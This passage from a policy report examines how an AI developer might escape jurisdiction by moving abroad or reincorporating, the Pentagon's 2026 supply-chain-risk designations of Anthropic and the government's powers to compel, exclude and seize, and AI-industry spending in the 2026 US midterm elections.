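"Moving abroad" can mean moving the legal seat, the people, the computing or the market a company serves. Different laws follow each of them.

| What moves | Laws that depend on its location | Manus and Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Directors' duties, shareholders' rights to sue, company registers | Manus had companies in Singapore and the Cayman Islands, but China looked past them |
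| People | Criminal and employment law, income tax, travel bans | Most of the team left China, but the founders went back for a meeting |
| Computing | Building and power permits, chip export rules, seizure orders | Manus used other companies' models, so it had little to move |
| Market served | Product safety, consumer, data and competition law | Manus sold abroad, but Meta needed advertisers in China |

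The Manus order also tied jurisdiction to the place where a company first developed its technology, which the company cannot change. Some laws also apply to people wherever they live. US citizens abroad, for example, are still subject to US taxes and sanctions law. The four executives could base their company in Singapore and live there, but as Americans they would still owe US tax and could still face prosecution for fraud on a US stock exchange.

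### Leaving Delaware

Moving only the legal seat is much easier, especially within the United States. American courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes between a company's directors and shareholders, even if the company has no office there. Delaware has long been the most popular choice. A company can switch to Texas or Nevada by a vote of its board and shareholders, without moving any staff.

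In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Tesla's pay award to Elon Musk, worth about $56 billion. The judge found that Musk had controlled the negotiations although he owned only about 22% of the shares, and that Tesla had not properly informed the shareholders who approved the award. Musk moved SpaceX's legal seat to Texas within weeks, and Tesla followed in June. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the award in December 2025, when Tesla had been a Texas company for 18 months.

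In a second ruling, in April 2024, Delaware's Supreme Court held that judges would examine the fairness of any deal between a company and its controlling shareholder unless both an independent committee of directors and the other shareholders had approved it.

Texas and Nevada offer insiders more protection than Delaware does. Since May 2025, Texas has let listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, for shareholders who want to sue directors on the company's behalf. Tesla adopted a 3% minimum within days, when a stake that size was worth more than $30 billion. In Nevada, directors and officers normally owe damages only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. This rule can excuse some disloyal conduct for which directors would owe damages in Delaware.

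In February 2025 Delaware's Supreme Court let Tripadvisor move to Nevada without proving that the move was fair to shareholders, partly because its directors were not trying to escape an existing lawsuit. The four executives could make future claims harder to win by moving their company to Nevada, but they could not erase claims that already existed.

### How competition weakens duties for companies that stay

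Delaware gets more than a quarter of its revenue from the companies incorporated there, so it could not ignore these departures. Meta was reportedly considering leaving too. The governor signed a law known as SB 21 in March 2025, about five weeks after legislators introduced it. Approval by either an independent committee or the other shareholders is now enough for most deals with a controlling shareholder. The law also limits which company records shareholders can inspect, usually to formal documents such as board minutes.

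Also under SB 21, nobody with less than one third of the votes can count as a controlling shareholder unless they have the right to elect most of the board. A 22% stake like Musk's in Tesla would no longer be enough to qualify. If the four executives together held 30% of a Delaware company and ran it, a court could not treat them as its controllers on that basis, though they would still owe duties as officers and directors.

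Shareholders challenged SB 21, arguing that the legislature had taken away powers that the state constitution gives to judges. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the law in February 2026. The law therefore applies to Delaware companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which had to move or ask its shareholders. SB 21 did not remove OpenAI's separate promises to the attorneys general.

In 1974, the law professor William Cary called this competition between states a race to the bottom, because managers propose where to incorporate and prefer lenient states. Ralph Winter, another law professor, replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose law let managers cheat them, so states also have a reason to protect shareholders. Winter's argument is strong for a listed company that needs to raise money, but weaker for a rich AI developer whose founders hold most of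 the votes. The argument also covers only harm to shareholders, who might profit greatly if the company used its AI to gain political power.

xAI is an example of how little a legal seat can demand. It incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a status similar to OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and gave it up within about a year. Nobody outside the company had to agree.

### Laws that reach across borders

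A government can also regulate foreign companies because of their effects in its own market. In 2001 the European Commission blocked a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, that the US Justice Department had largely been willing to allow. The Commission had authority because both companies sold enough in Europe, so they could not have escaped it by moving their headquarters.

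The EU's AI Act works in a similar way. It applies to anyone who puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to companies outside the EU if their system's output is used there. An American firm that scores job applicants for an employer in Paris would come under the Act even if its servers were in Texas. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

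The four executives could avoid most of the Act by never releasing their model. If they used it only in California to trade American shares, it would not be on the EU market. But if they used it to choose which workers to dismiss at the German robot manufacturer they had bought, its output would be used in the EU.

The United States can enforce its laws against foreign companies that use the dollar, because banks abroad usually settle dollar payments through accounts in New York. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to breaching US sanctions by moving money for customers in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, although much of that business was legal in France. The bank agreed to pay nearly $9 billion.

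Chips give the United States a similar power. Its export rules can cover a chip that a foreign factory makes for a foreign customer, if the factory uses American technology or equipment. In 2020 the US government used such a rule against the Chinese company Huawei, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped supplying it that September. The rule badly hurt Huawei, whose revenue fell by 29% the next year, though part of the fall came from the sale of its cheaper phone brand. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made in China, a partial substitute for the supply it had lost.

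Such laws can also conflict. The United States forced the Chinese company ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business, just as China forced Meta to give up Manus. ByteDance could at least read the government's reasons and argue its case up to the Supreme Court, which ruled against it in January 2025. Either government may be able to block the plans of a company that serves both countries.

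### Could a frontier developer leave?

Manus could leave China within months because it had few employees and used other companies' models. A frontier developer would have to move thousands of people and find new sites for data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Most of its chips would probably come from Nvidia. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, mainly in Taiwan, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China had 15%.

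Gulf states have money and energy, but they too need American permission to buy the best chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department let one Emirati and one Saudi company each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. A developer that moved there against the US government's wishes could expect to get no more chips. It might also lose its American customers, and its European ones if it refused to follow the AI Act.

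Smaller host countries have their own reasons to cooperate. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it expects companies there to take them into account, according to AsiaOne's *Alice Huang, tied to Nvidia CEO, was barred from re-entering Singapore* (2026). In November 2026, Singapore was still investigating Megaspeed, the company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China.

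A developer that wants to keep training the best models therefore cannot escape the law for long by moving, because it needs new chips and customers. But the four executives might want only to use the model they already have. Running a finished model for a few people takes far fewer chips than training its successor, and chips they already own would work for years without a new licence. They would also need no customers if the model earned money by trading. Their lead would shrink as competitors caught up, but they might need only a year or two.

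The few countries that control the supplies must also be willing to use that power. Delaware loosened its law after some companies left and others threatened to, and a national government might do the same for an AI developer even if the developer could not realistically leave. If the government stayed strict, it would probably have months of warning, because nobody can move a large data centre secretly, and in that time it could use all the powers it has over companies still in the country.

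## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic: government powers to compel, exclude and seize

Unlike a customer or investor, the US government can order an AI developer to sell its products, demand its records, exclude it from government work and, if Congress allows, take its property. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use two of these powers against Anthropic because the company would not let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon then excluded Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". One federal court has ruled that the exclusion was unlawful retaliation, and another has upheld a parallel exclusion under a different statute.

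### From a contract term to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed the military some uses that it denied other customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but prohibited two: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model once it was running on military systems.

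In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law does not address. The Pentagon argued that a supplier should have no veto over military decisions. Its argument has some force, because elected officials, unlike contractors, answer to voters for those decisions. But if Amodei is right about surveillance law, a promise to follow it protects Americans less than it seems to.

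On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

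Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. They relied on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of its designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk twice, under separate laws (Anthropic (2026), appeal brief). On 9 March the company challenged each designation in a different court. It had to use separate courts because the 2018 law requires challenges to be filed directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of notice (Hickey (2026), *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

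| | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the military procurement laws | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
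| Did officials punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, they excluded it for refusing a contract term |
| Could the Pentagon act first and hear Anthropic later? | No, because nothing was urgent | Yes, because it needed to move quickly |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code. A supplier that openly insists on its contract terms does not fit that description. The Pentagon had dropped its original claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and argued instead that the company might poison a future version. Lin replied that many defence suppliers could do the same, so only its public disagreement with the government set Anthropic apart. She also found that the wrong official had written the risk assessment, and that the record lacked the discussion of milder measures that the law requires.

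Hegseth's order against contractors was the easiest part of the case because the government conceded that no statute allowed it. Lin struck it down along with the section 3252 designation and several agencies' bans, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

The appeals court in Washington read the 2018 law more broadly. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition of risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic said it had no remote off switch, but the judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

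This reading fits the words "any person", but it would let the Pentagon exclude almost any AI developer, because they all train new versions of their models. Judge Karen Henderson similarly warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's records point to a narrower law.

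Both rulings can stand because each concerns a different designation. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. Claude therefore stays out of the Pentagon's supply chain, while civilian agencies may use it and military contractors may deal with Anthropic on other work. But the two courts contradict each other about why Hegseth acted, and only a higher court could settle that.

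On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending in November (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

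The government acted much faster than the courts. The ban came three days after Hegseth's ultimatum. Lin suspended the measures before her within a month, on 26 March, but did not issue her final ruling until August. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges interfering with military purchases during a conflict. Anthropic had estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone.

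### Ordering a company to sell

Hegseth never carried out the second threat. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, so that the military could get supplies ahead of civilian customers. The act lets the president require a company to accept an order that promotes national defence and to fill it before its other orders. The Pentagon uses this power routinely, mostly for parts and materials. In March 2020 President Trump used it to make General Motors produce ventilators.

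It is doubtful whether the Act could have forced Anthropic to drop its restrictions. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for an item the company does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its two prohibitions were regular terms, and that a Claude retrained for autonomous weapons would be a new product. The government could have replied that it wanted the same model under a different contract, since the limits were never part of the software. No court has ruled on the question.

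The Act also lets the government demand information from companies, with subpoenas if necessary. In October 2023 President Biden used this power to make developers report on the training and safety testing of models that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The power remained in the statute, and a president could use it to ask what a company's unreleased models can do.

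Anyone who wilfully defies either kind of order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is too small to matter to an AI developer, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court to enforce the order.

Most of the Act is temporary. The extension in force during the dispute ran until 30 September 2026, so any later order depends on Congress renewing the Act again.

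### Freezing assets and keeping inventions secret

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law behind most US sanctions, lets the president freeze only property that involves some foreign interest. The government could argue that even large American AI developers meet this condition, because they have foreign shareholders and customers.

On 20 February 2026, four days before Hegseth met Amodei, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this law does not let the president impose tariffs. The ruling did not affect the power to freeze assets. But it makes bolder uses of the law harder to defend, because three of the six justices in the majority also said that Congress must speak clearly before a president can claim a power of such economic importance. An order taking control of a leading American AI company would probably raise the same objection.

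The 1977 law also does not allow the president to restrict trade in "informational materials", and federal judges blocked an attempt to ban TikTok in 2020 partly for that reason. An AI developer could argue that its model's answers are informational materials too. The law lets the president freeze property far more easily than take ownership of it. The president can confiscate only foreign property, and only if the United States has been attacked or is engaged in armed hostilities.

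Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if publishing it would harm national security. The patent office issues the order, usually at the request of a defence agency, for up to a year at a time. About 6,000 orders are in force. Disclosing the invention can bring two years in prison. The inventor can claim compensation for losses the order causes.

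These orders apply to inventions in patent applications. AI developers usually protect their model weights and training methods as trade secrets, so the government has no application to review. Officials also can't classify a discovery just because a company made it, since the presidential order on classification covers only information that the government owns, controls or has produced for it. A developer working under a classified contract may be bound by secrecy, but one that funded its own discovery normally is not.

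### Seizure and the steel mills

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation", normally the market price. The rule covers trade secrets as well as land. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that the government could owe the chemical company Monsanto compensation for disclosing its confidential pesticide data.

A secret model would be very hard to price. Nobody has sold one openly, and its value depends on how long the company stays ahead of its competitors. If the government copied the weights and left the company its own copy, the two sides would argue about what the company had lost. A compensation claim can take years, and the government would have the model throughout.

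The president also needs legal authority to take property, even if the government pays the owner. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Truman argued that the army needed steel and that his constitutional powers were enough to authorize the seizure. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 on 2 June, and he returned the mills.

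Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion became the most influential. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the act conflicts with what Congress wants. Truman's seizure fell into the last category because Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents such a power in 1947.

A president who wanted to seize an AI model today would therefore look for a statute that allowed it. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A 1948 conscription law still allows the president to take over a company's plant if the company refuses certain orders for the armed forces. It was written with factories in mind, and nobody has tested whether it covers a file of model weights. If the company's leaders used the model to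 commit a crime, investigators could seize a copy with an ordinary search warrant, but as evidence rather than for the government's use.

Anthropic argued that Trump's ban on its products exceeded the president's powers, as Truman's seizure had in the steel case. Lin rejected that claim because Anthropic had not shown that Trump clearly lacked the authority. Unlike Truman, who had taken property, Trump had told agencies what not to buy. Anthropic won instead on free speech and fair procedure, arguments that might be of little use to a company that had never criticised the government and had received a proper hearing.

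### What companies tell the government by agreement

Much of what the government knows about unreleased models comes from their developers. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on its Mythos model before letting anyone outside the company use it in April 2026. This was about a month after the Pentagon labelled the company a risk. News outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, was using the model.

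Voluntary briefings can be more useful than forced ones, because officials do not have to know what to ask. But the company decides what to include and can stop at any time. A legal demand, or a standing duty like the one in California's SB 53, also applies to companies that would rather say nothing.

The White House has so far preferred agreements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. (Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that on 3 December the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the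 companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

An outside auditor could discover misuse such as four executives running an unreleased model for themselves. But the companies hire the auditors, and the deadline for hiring them is a month before the standards are due. These deadlines are promises rather than legal requirements, although regulators could sue a company for deceiving customers if it falsely claimed to have complied.

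### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the methods that keep data and messages secret. The agency wanted to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with it, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

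Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December. They announced no pause and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The NSA may have asked because it had no clear power to order a pause. The Defense Production Act mainly lets the government make companies produce things, a secrecy order requires a patent application, and the government had no authority to classify the findings. Export controls could stop the companies from sharing some of the work with foreigners, but would not stop Americans from doing the work. Still, both companies had seen what happened to Anthropic in March and June, so a request from a security agency may carry more weight than its legal force suggests.

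There are good reasons to keep such findings within a small group while engineers repair the affected systems. But the NSA also benefits from weaknesses that nobody repairs. It reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told the company only after losing control of the tool that exploited it. In May 2017 criminals used that tool to spread the WannaCry virus, which disrupted hospitals across Britain.

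The government has tried to control private cryptography before. In 1978 it put a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew the order within months after a public outcry. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies.

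### A check on companies or a prize for officials

These powers are probably the strongest check on a private group with a very capable model. A bank or cloud provider can refuse to serve the group, but only the state can freeze its money, arrest its members and order it to hand over records. Unlike an investor, the state does not have to prove a financial loss first, and it can act in days.

The same powers could let officials take the capability for themselves. Forethought's researchers worry as much about a head of state using AI to seize power as about a company doing so. A head of state who lacks access to the best models could try to get it by issuing a priority order or threatening a company's business. The two uses Anthropic refused to allow also matter most for seizing power. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might disobey, and mass surveillance could identify opponents.

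The evidence from 2026 supports both readings. Nothing in the court record shows that Hegseth wanted more than a military free of its suppliers' conditions, which most armed forces would want. But he was willing to use a law against sabotage to get it, and one court has let him. Forethought's researchers had hoped that supply contracts would restrain governments, and the Pentagon could not rewrite Anthropic's terms. But it turned to OpenAI instead, so a developer's refusal limits the government only if its competitors refuse too.

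Congress could reduce the danger by separating the power to stop a private group from the power to use its model. For example, a statute could let officials suspend access to a dangerous model for a few weeks, but require a judge's approval before any agency ran it. The US has no such law, and the existing powers come mostly from laws written to deal with steel, ships and foreign spies.

All these powers depend on the government knowing that the capability exists. The NSA knew about the weaknesses in cryptography because two companies reported them. If the four executives had found the same weaknesses with an unreleased model and told nobody, the NSA would have had no reason to call them. Excluding their company from Pentagon contracts would hurt them only if it sold to the military.

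If an employee did report them, officials could demand the company's records and begin a criminal investigation within days. Whether they did would depend on who held office and how those officials regarded the company. Executives who feared losing their model to the government would therefore have a strong reason to influence who gets elected.

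## AI money in the 2026 US elections: campaign finance and regulatory capture

US law limits how much a person may give to a candidate, but not how much they may spend on advertisements for that candidate without coordinating with the candidate. In the 2026 midterm elections, AI companies and the people who own or work for them used this freedom to try to choose the lawmakers who would regulate them. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI groups spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress, and that the candidate they spent the most on in a competitive November race lost.

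### Who paid

Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend without limit if they stay independent of candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and wants light regulation under a single national AI law that overrides state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

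The network said in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but its committees' official filings show only about $76 million. The rest may be pledges or money in its nonprofit arm, which does not have to name its donors.

A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and opposes a federal override of state laws. Citation Needed's *Public First* shows about $3.2 million in donations from Anthropic's staff, including $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit parent, Public First Action, but Anthropic (2026) says the group may not use that money to influence any candidate's election. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that the restriction became public only after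 a reporter asked whether the first gift complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors.

Anthropic's money may still help the group's candidates indirectly. A nonprofit of this kind must generally spend less than half its money on campaigning, so spending more on public education allows it to spend more of other donors' money on elections.

Meta concentrated on state elections, setting up four super PACs with $65 million and starting in Texas and Illinois (The Decoder, *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*). The super PACs had spent only about $1.9 million by June, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*.

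| | Leading the Future | Public First | Meta's committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz ($50 million), the Brockmans ($25 million) | Anthropic's staff ($3.2 million) and the nonprofit parent | Meta ($65 million) |
| Spending on races | $37.6 million in 50 federal races | $23.3 million in 14 federal races by October | About $1.9 million by June |
| Largest race | $8.2 million against Alex Bores in New York | $13.2 million for Bores | State legislative races |

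AI and large technology companies still accounted for a small share of corporate spending on the midterms. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* counted $517 million in total, $60 million of it from those companies.

### What the money achieved

Fox News reported that Leading the Future claimed early victories in primaries in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois. Such claims can mislead, because a group can raise its success rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, which Leading the Future copied, claimed to have won about 92% of its races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

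The AI groups did little better in November. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent about $5 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of that day's 41 ballot measures about them, Stan reported. AI and cryptocurrency groups together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

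By late October, the AI groups had largely withdrawn from close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Brockman had also dropped plans for a second $25 million gift, telling staff it was "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, attributes the decision to pressure from OpenAI's employees, though no campaign law required Brockman to listen to them.

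### New York's 12th District

The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, had co-written New York's RAISE Act on AI safety. By February 2026 Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First's Democratic arm had spent $450,000 in response, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). In its advertisements, Leading the Future attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a software company that supplies US immigration authorities, and said little about AI regulation.

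Spending grew until the vote on 23 June. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Rogelberg (2026) counts $8 million spent against Bores and $19 million spent in his support, including money from safety groups outside the Public First network. Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, another assembly member, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite and received $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor.

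Leading the Future had defeated Bores, and Public First had lost despite spending more. But Lasher then promised to pursue much the same AI policy as Bores and told both companies that he would not take his cues from them.

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent on one primary might decide not to sponsor an AI bill. That effect could matter more to the industry than who wins the seat, but nobody has measured it. Bores thinks the attacks drew attention to AI, which would have worked against their funders.

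### The limit on gifts and the freedom to spend

In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may limit gifts to candidates, because large gifts can buy favours, but may not limit what people spend on their own political speech. In *Citizens United* (2010) it gave companies and unions the same freedom to spend. Two months later, a federal appeals court held that people may give unlimited sums to groups that only spend independently of candidates. These groups became known as super PACs.

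For the 2026 elections, a person could give a candidate $3,500 for the primary and the same again for the general election. Andreessen's $25 million for Leading the Future was about 7,100 times that limit:

25,000,000 ÷ 3,500 ≈ 7,143.

A company may not give its own money to federal candidates, but it can run a committee that collects voluntary donations from employees, as Anthropic has done since April. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) puts the limit at $5,000 a year per employee. The ban on donations by federal contractors applies to the company but not to its executives' personal money, so OpenAI's Brockman could give millions even though OpenAI works for the Pentagon.

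If a super PAC plans an advertisement with a candidate, the law treats the cost as a contribution to the candidate, and the $3,500 limit applies again. The Court reasoned that help a candidate did not arrange is less useful and so less likely to buy a favour. This reasoning is doubtful when a donor spends $8 million in one district, since every candidate there knows who paid. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission (FEC) also let outside groups coordinate door-to-door canvassing with campaigns.

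The Supreme Court relaxed the rules again on 30 June 2026, when it struck down caps on what political parties could spend in cooperation with a candidate. The justices held, by six votes to three, that the caps violated the parties' free speech rights, according to *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (Martin and Totenberg, 2026). The caps for a Senate race had ranged from $127,200 to $3.9 million, depending on the state (The Washington Times, 2025).

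Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination* notes that the ruling leaves in place the limits on gifts to parties and the coordination rules for outside groups. Andreessen still could not give a party $25 million for its campaigns. But a joint fundraising committee can take one cheque for several hundred thousand dollars and divide it among many party committees, which can now spend far more of the money after consulting the candidate.

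### Disclosure and the missing commissioners

Super PACs must report large advertising purchases within a day or two, but they have longer to name their donors. Voters in November 2026 could not see gifts that super PACs received after mid-October, because the next regular reports were due in December. When a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the filing usually lists only the nonprofit, not the nonprofit's own donors.

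A committee's spending can also be hard to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to the Intercept's analysis as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog says this breaks disclosure rules. Since the Treasury's exemption, no federal register lists the owners of such companies.

The FEC has six seats and needs four votes to open an investigation. It fell below four members in May 2025, after President Trump removed one commissioner and others left, and by October it had two. It therefore could not act on new complaints while Leading the Future was raising its first $50 million. The government has five years to bring a case, so a later commission can still pursue violations from that period, but only after the winners have taken office.

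The civil penalties also bear little relation to what a donor might gain. The maximum for a deliberate violation is normally twice the money involved. If a donor illegally concealed a $10 million gift that helped block an AI law, and blocking it was worth $1 billion to the donor's company, the penalty F would be at most $20 million and the gain G fifty times that. Serious deliberate violations can also bring up to five years in prison, which is a stronger deterrent if prosecutors take up the case.

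### Does money change votes or policy?

Political scientists have found that campaign spending affects voters less than its scale suggests. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections, and their best estimate of the average effect on voters' choices was zero. Persuasion worked better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow their party. This supports the AI groups' decision to spend mostly in primaries, though spending in support of Bores did not prevent his defeat.

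Evidence that donations buy legislators' votes is also weak. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere et al., 2003) reviewed about 40 studies and found no significant effect, or an effect in the wrong direction, in roughly three quarters of the tests. Donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them, which makes it easy to mistake agreement for influence.

Money seems to buy access. In an experiment, Kalla and Broockman (2016) had a campaign group request meetings with 191 congressional offices. When the group described its members as donors, senior officials agreed to meet them more than three times as often as when it described the same people only as constituents.

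These studies mostly measured the effects of human campaign staff and ordinary advertisements, and a strong AI model might be more persuasive. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had a chatbot argue for Kamala Harris in conversations with Trump supporters. The conversations moved them 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a political video. But the participants had agreed to take part, and most voters would probably not sit through a political argument with a chatbot.

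### How an industry captures its regulator

Campaign money is only one means of regulatory capture. Lobbying has no spending limit, and it continues between elections. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024. Its lobbyists can offer busy legislators research and draft text as well as the company's opinion.

Companies can also gain influence when people move between government and industry. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues (2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a senator, and found that their revenue fell by 24% when that senator left office. Clients had evidently been paying for the connection. In the other direction, David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House's AI and cryptocurrency adviser in 2025 under ethics waivers that let him keep some investments.

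Officials also depend on companies for information. Under SB 53, for example, California's emergency office learns about the risks of internal models from summaries that the developers write. An honest official may still accept a company's view of what is dangerous, because nobody else has tested the model.

Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that capture is easiest when voters are not paying attention. Rogelberg cites a survey in which AI ranked 29th among 39 issues, and that low ranking should have helped the industry. But data centres are large and visible, and the super PACs' spending became news. If the industry wants to shape rules without public attention, it may do better to hire lobbyists than to spend $8 million on television advertisements.

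Regulatory capture is easier to allege than to prove. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that a critic should show that the policy moved away from the public interest and that the industry's efforts plausibly caused the move, not just that the industry likes the policy.

### The effort to override state AI laws

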